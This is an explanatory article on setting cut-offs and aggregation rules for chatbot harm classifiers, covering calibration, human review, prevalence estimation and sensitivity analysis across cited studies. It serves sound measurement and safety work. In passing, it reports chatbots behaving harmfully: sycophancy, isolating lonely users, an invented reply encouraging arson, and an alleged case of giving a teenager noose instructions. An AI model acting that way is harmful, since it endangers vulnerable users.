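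If the cut-off is set so that the number of flags matches the number of harmful messages, there are as many false alarms as misses, so the total is right even if many individual flags are wrong. Matching also doesn't remove structured error, meaning errors that are more common in some parts of a collection than in others. After matching, all seven language models that Yue and Vance tested still flagged harmless comments containing four or more words such as "you" and "your" at least 3.3 times as often as harmless comments with none. Haiku did not over-flag "you" in a set of chatbot dialogues, so this error may not occur in companion chat, though others might.

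**Each category can have its own cut-off.** An example in Mistral's documentation for an older, now deprecated filter sets cut-offs of 0.1 for sexual content and for self-harm. It blocks a request with a sexual score of 0.3, which a cut-off of 0.5 would allow. Separate cut-offs are better than a single one because they can reflect how bad a miss is in each category, and missing a suicide plan is worse than missing an insult. A cut-off of 0.1 for self-harm/intent would flag the invented message about giving away books, which scored 0.34. A cut-off of 0.95 for harassment would let the chess player's insult through.

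The drawback is that each category needs its own labelled examples, which are scarce for the rarest harms. False alarms also add up. If 13 categories each have a false-positive rate of 1%, and an app acts when any is flagged, the overall false-positive rate could be as high as 13%.

### Conformal calibration

A cut-off that gives a false-positive rate of 1% on a labelled sample may give a higher rate on new messages. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the cut-off that comes with a guarantee about this. It works as follows:

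1. Fix the classifier, including any prompt, and don't change it afterwards.
2. Collect messages that people have confirmed are harmless, and score them. Call the number of messages n.
3. Score the new message and count how many of the harmless ones score at least as high.
4. Compute p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).
5. Flag the new message if p is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate.

Suppose six of 999 harmless messages score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 7/1,000, or 0.007, and the new message is flagged at a limit of 1%. The guarantee holds because a harmless message from the same source as the other 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. The number p measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless message, not the probability that the message is harmless.

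Tied scores make the method flag fewer messages. If 30 of the 999 harmless messages share the highest possible score, p can never be lower than 31/1,000, so the classifier flags nothing at a limit of 1%.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared the conformal method with three standard methods for separating phishing and spam from legitimate mail, using 39,935 public emails. The standard methods were a raw cut-off, temperature scaling, and isotonic regression, which converts scores to probabilities with a rising step function. These three used one set of emails to set their cut-offs, and the conformal method used a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails. The target was a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison included BERT, a small language model trained on this task, and two chatbot models, both now old, that were given only a prompt.

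| Model | Distinct scores | Raw cut-off: false-positive rate | Raw cut-off: recall | Conformal: false-positive rate | Conformal: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling gave the same results as the raw cut-off for all three models. Isotonic regression also gave the same results for Claude and GPT-4o, but for BERT it went slightly over the target, at 1.3%. Because there are only ten or eleven distinct scores, rescaling them doesn't change which emails fall on each side of the cut-off.

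The conformal method met the target every time, but it didn't always help. BERT was already within the target, and its results hardly changed, though at a base rate of 2% the small difference meant 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails instead of 83. For GPT-4o, the method had to move the cut-off to the next available score, which lowered recall so much that Bista and colleagues would reject the model for this job. Averaging three randomised runs gave GPT-4o more distinct scores and a recall of 73.2%, but cost three times as much.

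Claude's result probably has more to do with tied scores than with statistical guarantees. The standard methods had 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to estimate a rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain an overshoot to 4%. More likely, many legitimate emails had the same score as the cut-off, and the filter flagged them all. A raw cut-off one step higher would have given the same result as the conformal method, which doesn't improve the ranking of messages.

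The guarantee also fails if the new messages come from a different source. When the team calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. A companion app that calibrated on harmless requests for recipes and homework help would have no guarantee for harmless role-play. The team recommends calibrating on at least 1,000 confirmed harmless examples and recalibrating after any change to the model or prompt.

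### Blocking and reviewing

When an app blocks a chatbot's reply, it interrupts the user, and nobody checks the decision first. Sending a case to a reviewer takes a few minutes of staff time and usually doesn't disturb the user. A false alarm therefore does much less harm when it leads to review than when it leads to blocking, so the cut-off for review should be lower than the one for blocking.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two cut-offs. The system acts on its own above the upper one, does nothing below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a person, who the paper assumes is always right. The cost rule extends to this case. Suppose the score p is the probability that a reply is harmful, and that a review costs 1 unit, wrongly blocking a reply costs 5, and missing a harmful one costs 20. Blocking without review has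 a lower expected cost than a review if (1 − p) × 5 is less than 1, which is true for scores above 0.8. Doing nothing has a lower expected cost than a review if p × 20 is less than 1, which is true for scores below 0.05. Without reviewers, the same costs would give a single cut-off of 5/25, or 0.2.

When it is hard to say how much harm each kind of mistake does, a team can instead limit how often each kind occurs. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) picks the pair of cut-offs that sends the fewest posts to reviewers while limiting both the share of hateful posts that the system allows and the share of harmless posts that it flags. The limit on missed hate is stricter. The researchers tuned the cut-offs on ordinary English and then applied them unchanged to posts that mix languages, where the error rates may exceed those limits.

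The number of moderators often determines the cut-off. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models a team that reads only the top-ranked tweets it has time for. Ten moderators who each read 60 messages an hour for seven hours get through 4,200 a day. If an app has a million messages a day, they can read the top 0.42%, and the cut-off is the score of the 4,200th message. Many flags are wrong even near the top of such a ranking. Averaged across languages, 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score were offensive but did not target a protected group, so they weren't hate speech by the study's definition.

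If this team doubled in size, it would flag twice as many messages even if users behaved the same, so the number of flagged messages doesn't measure how common harm is.

According to OpenAI's guide, when an app streams a reply as the model writes it, the moderation scores arrive only after the full reply is available. An app that uses those scores to block harmful replies therefore has to hold each reply back until its scores arrive.

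### Estimating how common harm is

A researcher who wants to know what share of messages are harmful doesn't need to decide about any particular message. Counting flags is a poor way to get the share, because the flag rate mixes true and false positives:

flag rate = recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b)

With the recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 2% from before, a base rate of 1% gives a flag rate of 2.8%, nearly three times too high. A base rate of 10% gives 9.8%, which is almost right, but only because the misses and false alarms happen to cancel. The formula can be solved for b:

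b = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This correction, named after the statisticians Rogan and Gladen, recovers the 1% from the 2.8%. But when harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the researcher believed the rate was 2% and it was really 2.5%, the corrected estimate would be 1.6% instead of 1%.

The simplest method uses neither a classifier nor a cut-off. Wu and Resnick (2024) note in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that a researcher who needs only one estimate for one collection can get an unbiased answer from a random sample with human labels. If people label 1,000 randomly chosen messages and call 20 of them harmful, the estimate is 2%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

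A classifier can make the labelling more efficient. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 messages score above 0.5, and people label 500 random messages from each side of that line. They find that 150 of the 500 high-scoring messages (30%) and 5 of the 500 low-scoring ones (1%) are harmful. The estimated number of harmful messages is 30% of 5,000 plus 1% of 95,000, or 2,450, which is about 2.5% of the total. Using the flag rate as the estimate would have given 5%. Here 0.5 only divides the messages into two groups for sampling. Another dividing line would change the margin of error, but the estimate would still be unbiased.

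Pinterest does something similar every day, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It is more likely to sample content with a higher risk score, and it gives that content less weight in the calculation to compensate. At a fixed labelling budget, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest keeps the measurement separate from enforcement, so the estimates stay comparable when enforcement cut-offs change.

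A language model labels Pinterest's samples, and people check a portion. The model's mistakes matter a great deal when a harm is rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it finds are false. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the labelling prompt mainly to reduce false positives, and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the error rate is too large to ignore.

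Researchers can also run the classifier on the whole dataset and correct the total with human labels. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) did this for 17.7 million tweets, using a random sample of 1,000 human-labelled tweets. In an invented example, a classifier flags 12% of all tweets as antagonizing. In the labelled sample, it flags 11%, but people label 14% as antagonizing. The classifier's figure for the sample is 3 points too low, so adding 3 points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 15%.

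### Letting users choose

A single cut-off also harms some speakers more than others, because toxicity classifiers wrongly flag African American English, and the friendly mock insults that some queer people exchange, more often than other text.

Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, tested an alternative in which users could override a chatbot's filter. Perspective scored the two- and three-word phrases in each reply, and the filter used the highest score. The filter showed replies below 0.35 and hid those at 0.7 or above. For replies in between, it told users which phrases had triggered it and asked whether they wanted to see the reply. Those who did could then choose whether to allow such phrases in future. In the comparison condition, the filter replaced every reply scoring 0.35 or above with "I don't know."

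Thirty volunteers from Google DeepMind talked to the chatbot about identity under both conditions, and the analysis covers the 27 who passed an attention check. Users chose to see the hidden reply every time they were offered one. When asked about future replies, they allowed the phrases 68% of the time, refused 15% of the time and put off the decision the rest of the time. The filter was triggered 2.4 times per conversation on average, compared with 4.8 with the fixed cut-off, and the average usability rating rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100.

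But users felt less able to modify the chatbot's responses when they could override the filter. Chien and colleagues suggest that the option may have led users to expect more control than they got. The volunteers came from internal groups interested in responsible AI, so they may be unusually willing to look at flagged text. The team set the lower cut-off at 0.35 partly so that the filter would be triggered often enough to study. No condition used a fixed cut-off of 0.7, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having a choice from the benefit of seeing fewer replies blocked.

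## How far results change with the cut-off

Changing the cut-off can barely affect the number of flagged messages or reduce it to almost zero, depending on how many messages score near the cut-off. For example, in one invented collection of 1,000 messages, nearly every score is close to 0 or 1. In a second invented collection of the same size, 280 messages score between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Collection | Flags at 0.3 | Flags at 0.5 | Flags at 0.7 | Flags at 0.9 |
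|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores near 0 and 1 | 104 | 100 | 96 | 85 |
| Many scores in the middle | 310 | 100 | 30 | 5 |

A researcher who used only a cut-off of 0.5 would report a flag rate of 10% for both collections. In the first collection, a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.7 would give nearly the same rate. In the second, the rate would be 31% at 0.3 and 3% at 0.7, so the 10% depends mostly on the choice of cut-off.

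Moving a cut-off changes the result only for messages that score between the old and new values, so a histogram of the scores shows in advance where the choice matters. It can matter more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT's model for the probability that each of 3,481 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. Few of the answers fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They then compared the labels produced by several cut-offs with the majority vote of five crowd workers. For offensive comments, the F1 score was similar at every cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 but fell substantially at 0.9. For toxic comments, it kept rising up to 0.9.

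A stable count also doesn't show that a classifier is accurate. The reasoning guard model whose scores were nearly all zero or one would flag nearly the same number of messages, and make nearly the same mistakes, at almost any cut-off.

### Level, ranking and order

Changing the cut-off can change any of the three kinds of result people draw from flags. The level is how many messages the classifier flags. The ranking is which speaker, group or app has more flags. The order is who had the first spike, the earliest message in a conversation to score above the cut-off.

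The number of flagged messages changes most predictably, because raising the cut-off can only remove flags. It can also change which speaker has more flags. Suppose a user writes five messages that score 0.95 and the chatbot writes twelve that score 0.6. At a cut-off of 0.5, the chatbot has twelve flags and the user has five. At 0.7, the user still has five and the chatbot has none.

Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Ahead*, provide a real example from GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared software. They collected 159 discussion threads that turned toxic and 207 that didn't. A language model read each thread, stopping before the first toxic comment if there was one, and summarised how the participants were treating each other. From the summary, it then estimated the probability that the thread would turn toxic. These are forecasts about threads, not scores for single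 messages, but a cut-off works on them in the same way. The published precision and recall figures imply these numbers of flagged threads, out of 366:

| Forecaster | Flags at 0.1 | Flags at 0.3 | Flags at 0.5 | Flags at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 359 | 145 | 77 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 | 218 | 146 | 117 | 80 |
| CRAFT (an older neural network) | 356 | 341 | 142 | 72 |

Qwen flags far more threads than Llama at a cut-off of 0.1, almost the same number at 0.3, and far fewer at 0.5. The most accurate forecaster, by F1 score, is Llama with an older prompt at 0.1 (0.850), Qwen with the team's own prompt at 0.3 (0.901), and Llama with the team's prompt at 0.5 (0.790).

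The paper's headline result is an F1 of 0.901. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same model and prompt would have had an F1 of 0.644. The team compared cut-offs on the same threads that produced the 0.901, which probably makes that score slightly too high. On 308 threads from another dataset, the best F1 was 0.797, though toxic threads were also rarer there.

A cut-off of 0.5 works badly for Qwen, probably because many toxic threads scored below it. In the same data, Qwen gave 68 threads a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and 61 of them (90%) turned toxic. Of the 214 threads between 0.1 and 0.3, only 22 (10%) did. The share of threads that turned toxic therefore rises sharply at around 0.3, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have missed 83 of the 159 toxic threads. These percentages would be lower in an ordinary software project, where far fewer than half of the threads turn toxic.

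### Who started it

The order can change easily because it can depend on a single message. In an invented role-play, the user's first message says that bandits have taken her character's sister, and it scores 0.22 for violence. The chatbot, playing a mercenary, suggests cornering the guard who let the bandits in (0.44). The user's character puts a knife to the guard's ribs (0.63). The chatbot then describes the stabbing (0.93).

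| Cut-off | First spike | Who "started it" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Message 1 | User |
| 0.3 | Message 2 | Chatbot |
| 0.5 | Message 3 | User |
| 0.7 | Message 4 | Chatbot |

Every row uses the same conversation. Because the scores rise steadily and the speakers take turns, each increase in the cut-off moves the blame to the other speaker.

A quick way to check for this problem is to see who wrote the messages that set a new high score for the conversation. Only these messages can be the first spike, because the first message to cross any cut-off must score higher than every message before it. If one speaker wrote all of them, changing the cut-off cannot change who crossed first. If both speakers wrote some, as here, the answer depends on the cut-off.

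This also happened in a small test of automated blocking, described in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025). A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional attachment, in this case a user's attachment to a chatbot. The researchers had Claude write 30 dialogues of 20 messages each. Ten were parasocial, ten had a sycophantic chatbot but no parasocial relationship, and ten had neither. After each message, they asked Claude five times whether the dialogue so far was parasocial, and they tried three rules for blocking it:

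| Rule | Yes votes needed | Parasocial dialogues blocked | Sycophantic dialogues blocked | Other dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Balanced | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Conservative | 1 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The number of votes needed to block a dialogue acts as a cut-off. Lowering it from five to one raised the wrongful blocks from none to 12 of 20, mostly dialogues in which the chatbot was merely sycophantic. It caught no additional parasocial dialogues, since the five-vote cut-off had already caught them all.

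The rule also affected which speaker triggered the block. Under the tolerant rule, a user's message triggered it in four of the ten parasocial dialogues and a chatbot's reply in the other six. Under the balanced rule, the user's opening message triggered it in one dialogue and the chatbot's first reply in nine. In three dialogues the trigger moved from the user to the chatbot, although the text was the same. Because Claude judged the whole dialogue up to that point, the message that triggered a block wasn't necessarily the one most responsible for it.

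The tolerant rule's perfect record is weak evidence that it would work in practice. Claude wrote the dialogues as well as judging them, and real attachments may be much less obvious. Even if real conversations resembled these, no false alarms in 20 dialogues is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%.

### Changing the classifier instead

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 can remove flags but can't add any. Switching to a different classifier can do both, so two classifiers may flag the same number of messages but quite different ones.

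Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected a million conversations between users and ChatGPT and ran two classifiers on them. One was Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, with a cut-off of only 0.1. The other was OpenAI's moderation model of the time, which its present model has since replaced. These are the shares of user messages that they flagged:

| Flagged by | Share of user messages |
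|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.1% |
| OpenAI's model | 6.1% |
| Either | 10.5% |
| Both | 3.7% |

Switching from Detoxify to OpenAI's model would reduce the number of flagged messages by about a quarter, but it would also change which messages are flagged. More than half of Detoxify's flags would disappear, and more than a third of OpenAI's would be on messages that Detoxify had not flagged. A researcher could defend any of the four figures as the share of toxic messages, and the highest is nearly three times the lowest.

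The choice of classifier can also decide whether users or chatbots look worse. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, ran Detoxify and OpenAI's endpoint on 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbot services:

| Classifier | Users' messages flagged | Chatbots' messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, cut-off 0.1 | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's "flagged" field | 2.9% | 3.2% |

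Users are more than twice as likely as chatbots to write something toxic when measured with Detoxify, but slightly less likely when measured with OpenAI's endpoint. The two classifiers also rank the chatbot services differently. Detoxify flagged Claude's replies most often (6.4%, compared with 3.7% for Grok), while OpenAI's endpoint flagged Grok's most often (6.3%, compared with 3.1% for Claude). The Claude figures come from only 946 conversations, so they are less certain than the rest.

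Changing Detoxify's cut-off wouldn't make the two classifiers agree. Lowering it until Detoxify flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' messages would push the share of users' messages it flagged even further above 4.1%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the classifiers are calibrated differently for how users and chatbots write. Part of the gap may also arise because Detoxify doesn't support every language in the collection and so scored only about 73% of it.

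The same cut-off also means different things for different classifiers. *sharetrawl*, a larger collection of publicly shared chats, includes flags from several classifiers. In the September 2026 version, Detoxify flagged 1.7% of about two million messages at a cut-off of 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored the same number of messages and flagged 4.8%, even though its cut-off was higher, at 0.9.

Whether the cut-off or the classifier matters more varies from study to study, so a careful study has to vary both. In the GitHub study, switching from Qwen to Llama at a cut-off of 0.3 changed the total by one thread, while raising Qwen's cut-off from 0.3 to 0.5 nearly halved the total. In *ShareChat*, the ranking of users and chatbots depended on the classifier.

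### What a sensitivity analysis should report

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with different reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion depends on them. For a study based on flags, this means recalculating the result at several cut-offs, such as 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the claim is that chatbots are usually flagged before users, the researcher should report how often this happens at each cut-off, because the number of flags alone doesn't show who was flagged first.

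In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) studied about 500 million comments from eight platforms and found that longer conversations tend to have a larger share of toxic comments. They counted a comment as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.6. The pattern remained when they lowered the cut-off to 0.5, and when they used two other classifiers on a further dataset. This is useful evidence, but 0.5 and 0.6 are close together. One of the other classifiers, Detoxify, may well share some of Perspective's mistakes because, as Yue and Vance point out, it was trained on data produced by Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective.

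How far results change also depends on what the researcher measures at each cut-off. Aleksandric, Pankaj and colleagues (2023), in *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety*, studied how Twitter users react to toxic replies. To choose a cut-off for Perspective, they labelled 943 tweets by hand and measured its accuracy at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy rose from 58% at 0.1 to 93% at 0.5, peaked at 95% at 0.6, the cut-off they chose, and was still 93% at 0.9.

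But only 64 of the 943 tweets (6.8%) were toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would also have been right 93% of the time. A cut-off of 0.6 was one percentage point more accurate than 0.7, a difference of about nine tweets. Accuracy was enough to rule out the lowest cut-offs, but it gave very little basis for choosing between 0.5 and 0.9. Precision and recall at each cut-off would have been more informative. The choice mattered because the cut-off determined which users in a dataset of about 528,000 tweets counted as having received a toxic reply.

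The report should also include the score distribution, so that readers can work out the count at a cut-off the researcher didn't try. It should include human labels for messages on both sides of the cut-off too. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and a researcher reads 100 messages that score between 0.4 and 0.5 and another 100 between 0.5 and 0.6. If 12 of the lower group and 15 of the higher group are harmful, the researcher has little reason to count one group and ignore the other. If the numbers are 10 and 60, 0.5 is a sensible cut-off.

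Reports should also give results separately for each category, because a common category can hide changes in a rare one. For example, a collection might have 900 flags for violence and 40 for self-harm at a cut-off of 0.5, but 880 and 6 at a cut-off of 0.7. The total would fall by only 6%, while self-harm flags would fall by 85%. Li and colleagues found that the best cut-off was 0.7 for hateful comments and 0.9 for toxic ones.

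Trying several cut-offs cannot reveal an error that is present at all of them. The dagger line from the fantasy game scored 0.88 for violence, so it counts as a spike at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A collection with hundreds of such lines would have a very stable count even if nobody had threatened a real person. Comparisons between parts of a collection have the same weakness. Yue and Vance found that a language model falsely showed toxicity rising deeper in comment threads, even at the cut-off that agreed best with human labels.

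The error in a score can also be larger than any plausible change of cut-off. One prompt that Pozzobon and colleagues rescored went from 0.11 to 0.89, which would change its label from harmless to toxic at a cut-off of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

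## From a flagged message to a flagged conversation

Harm classifiers usually score one message at a time, but the people who use them mostly want to know about conversations or users, so they need a rule for combining message scores. The choice of rule can matter as much as the cut-off.

### Messages, exchanges, conversations and users

A message is one turn by one speaker, and an exchange is a user's message and the chatbot's reply. A conversation is a thread of messages, and one user can have hundreds of conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues. They ran 12 on user messages, six on chatbot messages, two on exchanges and five on whole conversations. For each user, they then calculated the share of conversations in which a classifier found its cue.

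It is useful to judge a reply together with the message before it, because the same reply can be good or bad depending on that message. Validating someone's feelings, for example, may help in an ordinary situation but do harm in a dangerous one. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) judged replies from the companion app Replika against the simulated user's previous message.

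The percentage of messages flagged doesn't determine the percentage of conversations that contain a flag. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of the messages in 100 conversations of 20 messages each, which makes 40 flags. If each flag is in a different conversation, 40% of the conversations contain one, but if the flags cover every message in two conversations, only 2% do.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for two units side by side:

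| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three, seven and five times the share of messages, so there is no fixed conversion between them. The suicide figures also use different definitions. The user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

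Even with matching definitions, the two shares don't give the number of such messages per affected user. If a million users sent 50 messages each, the emotional-reliance figures would mean 15,000 messages from 1,500 people, an average of ten each. If the million users sent only ten messages each, the average would be two.

### Why long conversations collect false flags

The simplest way to classify a conversation is to flag it if any message in it has a flag. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a harmless message with probability a, so it correctly leaves the message alone with probability 1 − a. If its errors are independent, it leaves all n messages of a harmless conversation alone with probability (1 − a)^n. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

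1 − (1 − a)^n

| Messages in the conversation | Chance of a false flag if a = 1% | Chance if a = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% per message flags nearly two in three harmless conversations of 100 messages. If 20 of 1,000 conversations of this length were harmful and the classifier caught them all, it would also flag about 621 of the other 980, for a precision of 3%. To limit false alarms to 5% of harmless conversations at this length, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 2,000.

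Real errors aren't independent. If a classifier mistakes one line of a sword fight for a threat, it will probably do the same with the next line. Suppose that a tenth of all conversations are battle scenes in which the classifier wrongly flags 10% of messages, and that it makes no errors elsewhere. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, but only 10% of 100-message conversations get a false flag, instead of 63%, because all the errors fall in the battle scenes. For five-message conversations, the figure is 4.1%, close to the 4.9% from the formula.

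In this example the formula badly overstates the problem for long conversations. It always overstates the problem when harmless conversations of the same length differ in their false-positive rates but errors within each conversation are independent. There is some evidence that flags cluster. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for chatbot behaviours such as claiming to have emotions. In multi-turn conversations, detections persisted from one turn to the next far more often than independence would predict. But they counted all detections, including correct ones, and part of the clustering must come from chatbots that repeated the behaviour.

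If errors were independent, harmless 100-message conversations would be flagged 13 times as often as harmless five-message ones, compared with about 2.4 times as often if the errors were concentrated in battle scenes. In the second case, a researcher who used the formula for independent errors to correct for length would correct too much, and could wrongly conclude that long conversations were safer. It would be better to measure the error directly, by having people pick out harmless conversations of several lengths and counting how many the classifier flags.

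Phang and colleagues used the any-flag rule when they ran their classifiers message by message. They acknowledge that the rule can make false positives more likely in long conversations, and they added an analysis that adjusts for this. For their main study of ChatGPT traffic, they instead gave the model each whole conversation in a single query.

### Ways of combining scores

In an invented conversation of ten messages, the violence scores are, in order, 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08, 0.71, 0.12, 0.66, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.09. The user wrote the odd-numbered messages, including all three that score above 0.5, and the chatbot wrote the rest.

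| Rule | Result here | A case the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | Flagged | A harmless 300-message chat in which someone says a deadline is killing them |
| Highest score | 0.71 | A friendly chat with one insult at 0.91 ranks above a chat with a suicide plan at 0.34 |
| Mean score | 0.25 | One set of bomb instructions at 0.98 among 99 messages at 0.02 gives a mean of 0.03 |
| Share flagged | 30% | Ten threats in 200 messages (5%) rank below one threat in ten messages (10%) |
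| Three flags in a row | Not flagged | A user makes threat after threat, and the chatbot's calm replies break up the run |
| One judgement of the whole | Depends on the judge | A chatbot both manipulates a user and encourages self-harm, but the judge may name only one category |

Applying a 0.5 cut-off to a conversation's highest message score gives the same result as the any-flag rule, because the highest score is above 0.5 exactly when at least one message's score is. The highest score itself is useful only for ranking conversations, and a longer conversation still has more chances to produce a high score.

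Judging conversations by their share of flagged messages can reverse the length bias, so that short harmless conversations are flagged more often than long ones, even though the expected share is the same at any length. Suppose a researcher flags conversations in which more than 10% of messages are flagged, and the classifier wrongly flags each harmless message with an independent probability of 1%. In a harmless five-message conversation, one false flag is enough, and the chance of at least one is 4.9%. A harmless 100-message conversation would need 11, which would almost never happen.

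A single judgement of the whole conversation can take account of how the messages relate to each other, which none of the arithmetic rules can do, but it discards a lot of detail. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) prompts a language model to call a conversation "Safe" or "Unsafe", choose one of eight kinds of harm or "No Harm", and give a rating from 1 to 7. A researcher who kept only those answers couldn't tell whether the harm lasted for one message or fifty.

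The best rule for flagging a conversation depends on the purpose. An app meant to catch instructions for suicide should act on a single message, however long and pleasant the rest of the chat. Someone studying whether a chatbot habitually flatters its users needs the share or number of flattering messages, because one compliment is weak evidence of a habit.

### What a message loses on its own

In another invented chat, a user says he is going to set fire to his brother's car tonight, and the chatbot replies, "Do it." A classifier that receives only the reply will probably score it near zero, although it is the worst message in the conversation.

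Missing context also produces false flags. "I'm going to murder you for that spoiler" is a joke if the speakers are friends discussing a television series. People also quote other people's words. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) includes in its coding instructions a message about a hanging that does not count as suicidal because the user had pasted in song lyrics.

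One remedy is to give the classifier the earlier messages too. Phang and colleagues marked the message to be judged and included previous ones as background. Moore and colleagues supplied the three preceding messages. Three would be enough to interpret "Do it", but not the dagger line in the fantasy adventure, because the players may have set up the game forty messages earlier.

Some researchers deliberately leave out the conversation history. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model rate each exchange without the preceding ones. They reasoned that including several earlier bad replies may lower the model's rating of the next one, making it hard to tell whether that reply was a good answer to the user's message. This is a sensible way to compare individual replies. But they also gave the model a description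 of the user and of how the scenario was expected to end, so its ratings still depended on context that a classifier in a real app wouldn't have.

The relevant context may even be in another conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use when a later request would otherwise look ordinary. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the remaining share of unsafe responses could be large or small.

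In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested whether AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the live-streaming site Twitch, takes surrounding messages into account. They sent it 100 hateful messages, and it blocked 35. When they mixed the same messages with 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35. Reordering the messages changed none of its decisions.

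We would expect this result from a filter that classifies each message separately. However, the messages came from a dataset of social media posts and didn't form a dialogue. There would be little reason for even a filter that understood context perfectly to classify them differently, because an unrelated harmless post doesn't make a hateful one less hateful. A stronger test would put the same line after a threat in one chat and after a joke in another.

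Other parts of the audit suggest that AutoMod relies heavily on particular words. The team replaced group names with slurs in 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, and AutoMod then blocked every one. At a moderate setting, it also blocked 89.5% of a set of harmless sentences that used sensitive words to educate or empower people.

### Harm that builds without a spike

A conversation can also be harmful when none of its messages is, even read alongside the messages around it. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely user "I understand you better than they do" one evening, "You don't have to go if it drains you" a week later, and "I'm glad it's just us tonight" many times after that. OpenAI's endpoint has no category for isolating someone from friends, so every line might score below 0.05. The highest score, the mean and the share of messages flagged would then all be close to zero.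 Combining the scores another way wouldn't help, because none of them measures isolation.

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint in *JMIR Mental Health*, that this pattern is common in mental health. They write that people can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from others without any overtly unsafe text. Most safety tests grade a single reply or the end of a short scripted dialogue, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

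They want researchers to evaluate the whole dialogue and report how it changes from turn to turn, including when warning signs first appear, whether the user becomes more certain of a false belief, and whether the chatbot challenges it. They also want researchers to check short tests against much longer conversations.

The deaths described don't fully support the claim about unsafe text. In one case, a 16-year-old exchanged over 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot allegedly eventually gave him instructions for a noose. A classifier might well have flagged that conversation many times. The case is better evidence that risk can build over a long period than that it can build without a spike.

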